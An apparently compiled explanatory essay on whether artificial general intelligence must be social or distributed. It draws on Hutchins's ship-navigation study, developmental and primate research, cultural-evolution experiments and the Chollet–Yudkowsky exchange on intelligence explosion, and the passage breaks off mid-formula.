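# Does artificial general intelligence require distributed or sociocultural cognition?

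## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is distributed or social?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that can learn and perform well at roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. Most people picture it as one machine, but some researchers and philosophers think general intelligence belongs to societies and cultures rather than to single minds. Others reply that people rely on culture to make up for limits that machines need not have.

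The idea is about as old as the digital computer. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, "Intelligent Machinery", which remained unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. Turing wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. A man needs other people, whose techniques he absorbs over his first twenty years, and after that he may make a few discoveries of his own and pass them on. Turing concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. He still argued in the report that intelligent machines are possible, and he proposed educating them somewhat as one educates a child.

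Turing was talking about how people acquire their abilities and who makes discoveries. He did not say that a group can work something out without any of its members doing so. The best-known example of that idea comes from the US Navy.

### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treated the navigation team on a ship's bridge as a single cognitive and computational system. He had gone to sea in the 1980s to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period aboard how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over several people.

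Near land, a team of up to ten people has to work out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe one such "fix" in *Review Symposium*. First, a crew member announces the moment over the intercom. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look through alidades (sights with a compass scale) at three landmarks the team has already chosen. They report each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees, over the intercom. On the bridge, a recorder logs the bearings and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each one on a hoey, a protractor with a single arm, and draws a line on the chart through the matching landmark. The three lines form a triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team checks the sightings from time to time against radar, satellite and other readings. The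 navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and the log, and give orders to the helmsman.

A little geometry shows why one sailor's number is not much use by itself. Put the ship at $(x, y)$, with $x$ running east and $y$ running north, and a landmark at $(a, b)$. If $\theta$ is the bearing, in degrees clockwise from north, then

$$(a - x)\cos\theta = (b - y)\sin\theta.$$

One bearing gives one equation in two unknowns, so it places the ship somewhere on a line. A second bearing gives a second line, which crosses the first at a point. The third line should pass through the same point but never quite does, and the plotter can judge from the size of the gap how far the sightings agree.

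The sailor at the alidade knows the direction of a landmark but not the ship's position. The recorder has three numbers in a log, which nobody has yet drawn as lines. The plotter sees the position on the chart, but need not have looked at any of the landmarks. Disagreement between the sightings appears only when somebody has drawn all three on the same chart. Keller and Bazerman add that senior members of the team may understand everybody's job, but nobody is ever aware of everything that is going on. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins's own summary that each step is trivial for the person who takes it, and that the trivial steps, in the right order, make up the computation of the position.

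Some of the knowledge a ship's crew relies on may not be in any crew member's head. *Enaction, imagination, and insight* (Hutchins, 2007) explains how navigators calculate a ship's speed from two position fixes taken three minutes apart. They span the distance on the chart with dividers, move the dividers to the yard scale, and drop the last two zeros from the reading, so 1500 yards gives 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. A nautical mile is about 2025 yards, so the true speed is closer to 14.8 knots. Hutchins remarks that virtually all navigators know the rule but few know why it works. They can use it without rediscovering the relationship that someone else once noticed.

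The general view behind these examples is called distributed cognition. It holds that a system of people and tools can remember, calculate and decide, and that researchers can study these activities as properties of the system. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes three kinds of distribution: across the members of a group, between people's heads and their surroundings, and through time, since the products of earlier work change what later workers have to do. It treats culture as a store of partial solutions to common problems. "Sociocultural cognition" is narrower and refers to thinking that depends on the language, teaching, institutions and practices of a community.

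The navigation study describes in detail one kind of team, working under unusually strict rules. It shows that a group can reach a result through steps none of which requires an overview, but not that only a group could. The equation above does not require ten people, and one patient person could take the steps in turn if the ship kept still. The crew needs a team because it has only three minutes and the landmarks lie on both sides of the ship. Hutchins also says that two heads are sometimes no better than one, and when he simulated communities of small neural networks, he was surprised to find that more communication did not always help.

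### What the computer was a model of

Hutchins ended the book by arguing that the symbol-processing computer is a fair model of a social practice of calculation, and that it was a mistake to take it for a model of what happens inside a person's head. For decades many cognitive scientists had described the mind as a device that manipulates symbols according to rules, as a digital computer does. Hutchins traced this description to Turing's abstract machine of 1936, the theoretical ancestor of the computer, which follows the steps a person takes when calculating by hand: look at a mark, apply a rule, write another mark, and move along. When people calculate this way, the system that does the sum is a person with eyes and hands, together with paper and a notation that other people invented and taught. Turing's machine reproduces what happens to the marks but leaves out the person.

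In his 2007 paper Hutchins gives the history in brief. Classical cognitive science distilled its language from everyday observations of thinking that happens out in the open, and then applied that language by metaphor to inner processes that nobody could observe. Blomberg reports the strongest version, in which "symbol manipulation" is literally true of at least some systems of people and tools and only a figure of speech for a single mind. This goes further than the usual complaint about computer models of thought. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, observed that most critics concede formal reasoning to the computer and merely want the body and the emotions back. Hutchins concedes nothing of the kind. (The more common reading is alive and well: *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes the 1936 machine as modelling the human mind.)

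It would be a mistake to conclude too much from this, because a model's origin does not determine what it fits. Brains might manipulate symbols even if the idea came from watching people do so with pencils. Hutchins was also writing about classical, rule-following programs. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text, works differently, so his argument does not apply to it without extra steps.

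A few years later, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related claim about individuals in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and consults it wherever he goes. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument relies on a rule, which Blomberg quotes as the parity principle, that something in the outside world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head. Critics reply that a tool can help a person think without being part of the thinking. Otto's notebook still belongs to one person, whereas the navigation team, as Blomberg points out, has no single person at its centre. Hutchins credits the team as a whole with perception, memory and even confirmation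 bias. Someone could therefore accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind but deny that the team thinks. Some critics of the extended mind accept that the team computes but still deny that it thinks.

### One person or a civilisation

Whether a lone machine could have general intelligence depends partly on how demanding the definition is, and definitions of AGI vary widely. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several influential ones. Near the less demanding end, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield looks for generality in the flexibility that ordinary people show when they find their way around the neighbourhood, bargain at the market or bring up their children. Near the more demanding end, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity when he asks what it would take for machines to match or outclass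 human intelligence.

Under the everyday standard, which any competent adult meets, a single agent (a system that pursues goals by acting) can have general intelligence by definition, because an adult is one agent. Anyone who thinks that machines can have it only in societies must then explain what is different about machines. If the standard is instead what all of humanity can do, no individual has ever met it. The only thing known to meet it is a few billion people with their libraries and laboratories, so the claim that general intelligence belongs to societies just repeats the definition. Neither conclusion is a discovery about machines. Both standards also leave open how a machine would meet them. A single system might in principle match a civilisation, and it might take a group of machines to match one person.

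OpenAI's charter falls between the two. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No single human can do most of that work. A machine could meet the definition by outperforming one specialist at a time, but it would then have a range of skills that only an entire economy has.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI always contain choices like this about what is worth having, and that the people who write them often don't acknowledge it. Part of their reason is that "intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval. They pick out two assumptions about individuals. Most benchmarks attribute the ability to a single model, and most also have the model do its tasks alone. One could drop either assumption and keep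 the other.

In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) argue that if someone normally solves problems with other people, testing them alone will underrate their ability to achieve goals in the world. They also show that a small change can make an individual definition of intelligence social. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Bingley and colleagues let "agent" cover a group, to the extent that its members share higher-level goals and act as a collective. The definition can then apply to the crew on a ship's bridge as well as to each crew member.

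*Unsocial Intelligence* is a critical reading of definitions of AGI and contains no measurements. It openly favours democracy and participation, but it does not claim that the collective standard is the right one. It says that it is unclear, on the face of it, which goal is ethically preferable. If the paper is right that the standard is a choice, then nobody can settle whether AGI has to be social by quoting a definition of AGI.

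### Five claims

Even people who agree on a standard can mean several things by "general intelligence is social". At least five are worth keeping apart.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Human general intelligence developed through culture. | People who grew up without language, teaching or inherited tools, and who reason, plan and learn new subjects as well as other adults do. |
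| Inheritance | Any AGI needs the products of a culture, such as its texts, as input. | A system that learns only in a simulated world, or by self-play (playing against copies of itself), and then handles the full range of human tasks. |
| Participation | Any AGI must itself take part in the life of a community. | A system that learns from a fixed archive, then works with no contact with people or other agents, and still handles the full range. |
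| Collective | AGI must consist of many interacting agents. | One agent that handles the full range by itself. |
| Constitution | Intelligence is a property of agents together with their surroundings, never of an agent alone. | An agent that performs equally well whatever its surroundings, without notes or tools, so that only a change of agent makes a difference. |

It is tempting to read the table as a staircase on which each claim leads up to the next. It isn't one.

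Even if the origin claim is true, and everybody who can do algebra owes it to a culture, that is a fact about the route one species took, whereas the inheritance claim is about every possible route. Micronesian navigators traditionally find their way between islands without charts or instruments, and Hutchins argues that a single description of what has to be computed fits both them and the Navy, though their methods differ greatly. His comparison shows that one way of getting a result need not be the only way. It does not show that anyone can do without culture, because both methods are cultural traditions. In the inheritance claim, "input" should mean what the system itself learns from. The engineers who build a simulated world grew up in a culture, and if their education counted as input to the system, no experiment could refute the claim.

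Needing a culture's products doesn't entail needing to interact with its members. A castaway with a good library can draw on those products without any company. A machine might likewise need an enormous quantity of human text to learn from, but never need to communicate with anyone afterward. To show that it must also participate in a culture, one would have to add a premise, for instance that nobody can really understand a text without belonging to a community that uses its language. Some philosophers hold a view like this, but it needs a separate argument.

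An AGI could participate in a community without itself being made up of many agents. For example, a single machine could join a human laboratory, learn from its colleagues and argue with them about results.

The collective claim depends on how one counts agents, which is hard to do with software that anyone can copy. Hollan and colleagues suggest that one can view a group's organisation as a kind of cognitive architecture. They note that one can then also describe a single mind in social terms, as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky did when he called the mind a society of partly specialised agencies. But if the parts of one brain count as interacting agents, every human being is already a collective, and the claim is trivially true. It has content only if the agents could pursue goals separately.

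Even if general intelligence required a thousand such agents, the constitution claim would not follow, because it rules out any intelligence in an agent alone, whether narrow or general. Each of the thousand might have a narrow skill, such as chess or contract law, that it kept in any setting. It would then have narrow intelligence on its own.

The constitution claim is also the hardest of the five to test, because a defender can always reply that the task is itself part of the surroundings. Hutchins's work lends it some support. Hutchins (2008) warns against crediting individuals with cognitive properties that belong to the larger system, and *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* proposes turning from local examples of extended minds to the whole "cultural-cognitive ecosystems" around them. But Hutchins also wrote in 2007 that, for some phenomena, the skin or skull of an individual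 is exactly the right place to draw the boundary.

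## How much of human intelligence depends on culture?

Researchers can't ethically raise a child without a culture to test the origin claim, so the evidence is indirect. Psychologists compare toddlers with apes, and deaf people who were first exposed to a language late with those exposed early. Anthropologists study what happens to skills in small or isolated populations. These comparisons bear on two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is that each child needs a culture to become intelligent, and the other is that culture drove the evolution of human abilities.

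### First between people, then within the child

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1931) gave the idea about children its classic form in his "general genetic law of cultural development", where "genetic" means developmental. He proposed that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and later inside the child. He applied the law to voluntary attention, logical memory, concept formation and the will.

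Vygotsky's main example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother sees what the baby wants and fetches it. In time the baby directs the movement at her and shortens it to a gesture. The baby is therefore the last to understand what the gesture means. Vygotsky thought that reasoning develops in the same way. Children argue with each other before they can weigh up a question alone, and he took reflection to be an argument that a person has learned to have alone.

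The sequence alone does not prove the theory. Children may argue before they reflect merely because arguing is easier. Vygotsky's law also covers only the "higher" functions, which use signs such as words or a knot tied as a reminder. He wrote that "culture creates nothing", meaning that it can only modify abilities that nature supplies. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, Vygotsky (1978) adds that many functions are never internalized and continue to rely on external signs, as a ship's recorder relies on the log.

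Apes that grow up among people remain less like us than we would expect if contact with a culture were enough to produce human intelligence. The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks apes lack what he calls shared intentionality, which *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005) describes as the ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions, together with a wish to share states of mind. In *Cooperation and human cognition*, Moll and Tomasello report experiments in which an adult stopped halfway through a joint task or game. Every child, at 18 or 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult going again, and some pulled the adult over by the arm. Three young chimpanzees that had grown up with humans never tried, even when food was at stake, but three animals is a very small sample.

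In Tomasello's account, shared intentionality matters because it makes a "ratchet" possible. Somebody invents a crude tool, somebody else improves it, and others copy the improved version faithfully until the next improvement. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skill that grow over generations because each generation learns from the last and adds to it. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue in *The Gap is Social* that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not be very different cognitively from an ape, because it would have the human ability to absorb culture but no culture around it.

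### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the largest test of this account in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from starting school. The children should have done better on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans have a special ability to learn from others.

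| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The totals fit the second prediction better than the individual tasks do. The social total averages three scales, one of which is the demonstration task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore be distinguished by a general talent for grasping hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

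Critics object to how researchers compare apes with children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies in which the apes sat in cages and the children did not, and in which age, preparation and sampling also differed between the species. Herrmann and colleagues tested their apes in familiar rooms, some of them behind the same kind of plastic window as the children. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes, so nerves are less likely to explain the apes' failures. Many chimpanzees in African sanctuaries are orphans, but when *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared 14 orphans with 14 mother-reared apes, the orphans did worse only on the physical tasks.

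The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general ability, which seems a more serious problem. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks. In addition, the chimpanzees in the original study were ten years old on average, whereas the children were toddlers. Human adults do far better than chimpanzees on physical problems, but the original study doesn't show whether this is because of their culture or fifteen more years of brain growth.

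### Growing up without a language

The closest real cases to the imaginary desert-island child are deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign. These children have families, homes and tools, but they may not encounter a language they can perceive until they start school or later.

People who learn no language in early childhood have lasting difficulty with grammar. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2002 on deaf adults who had begun learning American Sign Language (ASL) well after infancy. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing did well on ASL grammar, while those who had no early language did poorly. It seems that children need some language early, but not necessarily the one they later use.

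Nicaragua's sign language provides evidence about thinking as well as grammar. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other until a special school opened in Managua in 1977. The pupils pooled the gestures they had used at home and within a few years had begun to form a new language, which younger arrivals made more systematic. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested whether signers understood that a person can act on a mistaken belief, which most hearing children grasp at four or five. Adults from the first wave, who had learned the language when it had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than signers about ten years younger. Two years later, some of these adults had learned more of those signs and had also become better at understanding mistaken beliefs. They had already had decades of ordinary social life, so social experience alone had not been enough.

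Other Nicaraguans never joined the signing community and use only "homesign", gestures of their own invention. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four such adults, all of whom held jobs and handled money. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were accurate up to three and only roughly right above that. Although they lived among people who count, they had not learned to represent large numbers exactly.

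Many other abilities survive a lack of early language. Jeffery Braden's *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* (1994) pooled many studies and found that deaf people score close to the hearing average on nonverbal intelligence tests, although most of them have hearing parents and many learned to sign late. Children without a language also invent gestures and combine them in a consistent order that nobody taught them. It would be absurd to describe any of these people as cognitively not very different from apes, so the desert-island prediction looks too strong. But unlike someone on a desert island, they grew up with relatives who looked after them, showed them things and responded to their gestures.

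The birth of the new language fits both sides of the argument. No adult gave the Managua children a complete sign language, so they must have supplied much of its structure themselves. But none of them had built one alone at home, and it took a community of children to do it.

Sceptics about AGI sometimes also cite feral children, but these cases are much weaker evidence because they cannot separate the effects of lacking a culture from those of cruelty, malnutrition or an earlier impairment. Victor of Aveyron, who came out of the woods in France in 1800, learned only a few words in about five years of teaching. Nobody knows what he was like before he was alone, and his parents may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. Genie, a girl whose father had shut her in a room in California until she was 13, learned many words after her rescue in 1970 but never mastered grammar. She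 had also suffered hunger and beatings.

### The collective brain

Language deprivation shows what one child loses without access to a culture, but the anthropologist Joseph Henrich is more interested in what a whole population can know. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovations emerge when many people who are good at copying each other live in well-connected societies, which act as "collective brains". They reject the view that a talented few invent things and pass them on to the masses, and add that individual brains evolved primarily for acquiring culture.

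Henrich illustrates this with lost explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two well-equipped ships to look for a passage through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island the next year, and all 129 men eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for generations, knew how to find seals at their breathing holes, make warm clothes from skins and build snow houses. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903, he learned from the Netsilik and did well.

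Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and a strong motive to use them, yet they failed to work out in a few winters what the locals already knew. This is hardly a clean experiment, because over a hundred sick men in one place were trying to live off land that supported small, scattered groups. They also had plenty of culture, though most of it was useless on the ice. Their deaths show that intelligence does not replace local knowledge, but they leave open whether intelligence itself comes from culture.

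Tasmania seems to show the process in reverse. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and only a few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. Bone tools and fish remains appear in older archaeological layers but disappear by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued in 2004 that the isolated population had become too small to keep up difficult skills. Copying introduces mistakes, and in his model a small population produces too few exceptional performers to make up for them. Others doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. Hunting seals and land animals may have been more worthwhile than fishing, and people who stop sewing thick clothes have less use for bone points.

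### Nets, knots and puzzles

Two experiments published in 2013 tried to create such effects in the laboratory. In the first, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. On each of 15 turns, players built one of the two, earned points for its quality, and could then study what another member of the group had done. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, made improvements more often, and more often kept both tools in use.

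Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had actually done worse. A simple calculation shows why it matters how one scores a group. Suppose each player has a 10 per cent chance of making an excellent net and nobody learns from anybody. The chance that at least one member of a group of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

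which is 19 per cent for a pair and 81 per cent for a group of sixteen. A large group's best net will therefore usually look better even if no culture is at work. To show that people benefit from one another, an experimenter has to find more improvement than this.

The second experiment is less open to this worry, because it varied how many people each person could learn from. *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, by Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, used chains of ten laboratory "generations". In some chains each newcomer could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in others from five. Performance on an image-editing task improved steadily over the generations with five teachers, but did not improve with one. In another test, the first generation had already learned to tie difficult knots, and the skill decayed in both conditions, but more slowly with five teachers.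 In the last generation of each test, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, by Kempe and Mesoudi, reports a similar result with 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles.

Henrich told reporters that "it's better to be social than smart" for producing fancy tools, according to History News Network. But the experiment didn't test which matters more, because it didn't compare smart, isolated people with less smart, well-connected ones.

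*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) compares people who learn from their predecessors with people who learn alone. Eighty people were arranged in ten chains of eight, and each person played ten unfamiliar video games with only two lives per game. After each game, the player could revise a written message and leave it for the next person. Later players got further and needed fewer moves. A separate group played alone with as many lives as they liked. In most games, the average chain and the average solo player reached the same level after roughly the same total number of lives. For these games at least, culture made up for each player's limited lives but added no ability that individuals lacked.

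### Does population size explain the past?

Experiments with students last an hour or two, but the collective brain hypothesis is about cultural change over millennia. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that the hypothesis fails on that timescale. They point out that the best-known models assume learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population, but in many hunter-gatherer societies children learn mainly from their parents. They also argue that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not fit the predictions.

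Evidence from living and recent societies is mixed on whether larger populations have more complex toolkits. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that they had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the relationship is usually absent, and the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better. *Expanding the causal menu*, a paper on how to explain the evolution of human behaviour, quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests fail to support the hypothesis.

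Henrich, Derex and several colleagues replied that models with quite different assumptions give the same result, and that young foragers who begin by copying their parents go on to copy more skilled people. They also argued that counting the members of one group misses the neighbours with whom it trades and intermarries. This point is reasonable, since a hunter-gatherer band is rarely a closed population, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If researchers can always redefine the relevant population after seeing the toolkit, no result will count against the hypothesis. The two sides may also mean different things by complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that some models define it by how hard a skill is to copy, others by how many parts it has or how much it improves fitness.

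The critics have the stronger argument about whether larger populations of foragers make better tools. The origin claim does not depend on that dispute, because a child may need a culture to learn to count either way.

### Did reasoning come first?

Copying alone is not enough to improve a tool such as a net, because someone has to notice that a new kind works better. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues that our ancestors made their living by reasoning about cause and effect. They could invent a trap or a way of removing a plant's poison within a lifetime, while the animals and plants they ate could respond only by evolving. People can share such know-how without losing it, so it made cooperation and language more valuable, and these in turn made know-how more valuable. Pinker therefore thinks that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together. The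 claim that individual reasoning came first and then made culture possible goes further than his.

An experiment with children lends the stronger view some support. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, asked 80 children between four and six to build the tallest tower they could from plasticine and sticks. The children worked in chains of ten, and each saw what others before them had built. The chains did not produce towers beyond what children could build on their own. Children that age already copy others extremely well, which suggests that building up improvements from one person to the next takes more than copying.

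On the other side, people often use methods that they could not have worked out themselves and cannot explain. For example, most of Hutchins's navigators could not say why the three-minute rule gives a ship's speed. The archaeological record also fits poorly with the view that better brains came first and culture followed. *The acheulean handaxe* considers the idea that an upgrade to the brain about 100,000 years ago sped up cultural change. That could account for the first scattered signs of modern behaviour in Africa, but it does not easily explain why these signs vanish between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and then return.

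The dispute about whether culture or individual reasoning came first may be partly misconceived, because learning from others can itself favour the evolution of better individual minds. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested two species under similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. Forss and colleagues take this to mean that a species with more chances to learn socially also evolves a better ability to solve problems alone. The study compared only two species, and their forests also differ in food supply, which might explain the result instead. But if the same thing happened in our ancestors, their culture and their individual reasoning each helped to produce the other.

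For humans, the origin claim is well supported in a moderate form. People need others to acquire a full language, and they seem to need language to count exactly beyond three or four. No adult has ever reached the usual human range of abilities without contact with other people. But deaf adults who grew up without a shared language still plan, work and solve problems, so a good deal of human intelligence develops with far less culture than most people get. Researchers don't yet know how much intelligence would develop in someone with no culture at all, or whether culture or individual reasoning did more to make our ancestors intelligent.

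## Does the human case show that every general intelligence must be social?

Suppose every human being does need a culture to become fully intelligent. It doesn't follow that a machine would. The argument from people to all possible minds needs a further step, which is easy to overlook when someone puts the argument in a single sentence. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. People develop general intelligence only by growing up in a culture.
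2. Most of what people can do depends on tools, texts and institutions outside any one brain.
3. Any other general intelligence would be like ours in both respects.
4. So any AGI will need a culture, and improving its "brain" alone will gain it little.

The deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared language suggest that premise 1 is too strong, though hardly anyone disputes a milder version. Some critics dispute premise 2 because they think individual talent matters more than tools at the frontier of knowledge. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which generalizes from people to all other general intelligences. The evidence for that step is closer to one observation than to billions, because all people have the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history.

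### Chollet's essay

The best-known version of the argument comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued against the idea that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better machine, which would do the same in turn, until machines far surpassed humans. He thought people who expect this imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without changing anything around it.

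Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He also pointed out that the intelligent systems we know, such as octopuses and humans, specialize in the problems their own species faces. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a head that turns.

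He then argued that a brain needs the right upbringing. He cited feral children to show that children raised outside human culture develop no human intelligence, but these cases are weak evidence. His example of a gifted child born 10,000 years ago is better. The child would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing, so most of their potential would have gone unused.

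Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's list of what a scientist relies on: computers, other researchers, paper notes, mathematical notation and the work of earlier generations. The scientist's own thinking may matter little more to the process than a single transistor does to a chip. Chollet concluded that circumstances limit what people achieve more than brains do, so improving only the brain would leave the main limits in place. In his view, civilisation is already the self-improving system that people worry about, and its progress is roughly linear because whenever one part improves, other parts hold it back.

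Chollet expected that civilisation as a whole would, over a long time, build machines more intelligent than a person. He thought that such a machine could not design its own successor alone, just as no person can.

His later work keeps some of this view but allows for measuring one system at a time. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. He treated generality as a matter of degree over some range of tasks, and he published a set of visual puzzles for a person or a program to solve alone. This position is far from his claim that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", but it leaves open his other claim, that a more efficient learner would gain little without better surroundings.

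### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, replied to Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

Yudkowsky accepts the "no free lunch" theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because it averages over all conceivable problems and most of those have no pattern to find. Imagine a program that predicts coin flips. If every sequence of flips is equally likely, heads and tails are equally likely next whatever came before, and no method can beat guessing. Real sequences are rarely like that. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace assumes only that the coin has some fixed bias, which could be anything. After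 $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the probability of heads next as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule puts the chance of tails at 1/6. The rule can learn any coin's bias, so it is more general than a program that always predicts heads with 73 per cent confidence. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule keeps predicting roughly even odds, whereas a person soon sees the pattern. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't be more general than a person.

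Yudkowsky compares the role of culture in a child's upbringing to that of light. The visual part of the brain does not develop well without visual input, though it is far from a blank slate. Our ancestors always grew up seeing light, so a brain that depended on light lost nothing. If a tenth of them had spent their childhood in the dark, he thinks we would probably have evolved to develop vision without light. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so we should expect them to depend on other people whether or not a brain could have come with the same information built in. Engineers can also build things that never evolved, such as steel skeletons and wheels.

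I find no gap in this objection to premise 3, but it leaves open how much someone would have to build in and where it would come from. If engineers copied it from human culture, the machine would have no upbringing but would still depend on a culture's products. That would count against the participation claim but not against the inheritance claim.

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for this to be strong evidence. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten ($0.5^{10} = 1/1024$), which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species. A genius has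 only a slightly better version of what everyone has, so the limits of the cleverest human need not apply to a mind with a different design.

Crivello, unlike Yudkowsky, disputes premise 2 directly and thinks that talented individuals are the bottleneck for new discoveries. Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while many professors had more time, more colleagues and better libraries. Crivello also cites Newton's discovery of calculus, but Gottfried Leibniz discovered it independently in the same period, which suggests that the mathematics of the day had brought it within reach of several people. Circumstances help to explain the timing of the discovery, though talent explains why Newton and Leibniz were the ones who made it.

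### Why not chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments would not also imply that humans cannot outdo chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, surroundings and companions. Someone reasoning from the cleverest chimpanzees might have concluded that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that surroundings put a fixed limit on every brain, but it is less effective against the claim that a better brain *alone* would gain little. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well overall on physical problems. People with more or less modern brains also lived for some 200,000 years before the first Moon landing, and used stone tools for most of that time. Human brains made the difference in power between the two species possible, since chimpanzees that grow up with people do not become scientists, but most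 of that difference came later, through culture. The comparison therefore shows that a new kind of brain can lead to enormous changes, but not that the changes come quickly or that one brain can achieve them by itself.

How quickly they might come depends on what else has to happen. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows what the guess assumes. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster, but a share $w$ of the original time went on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

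$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}.$$

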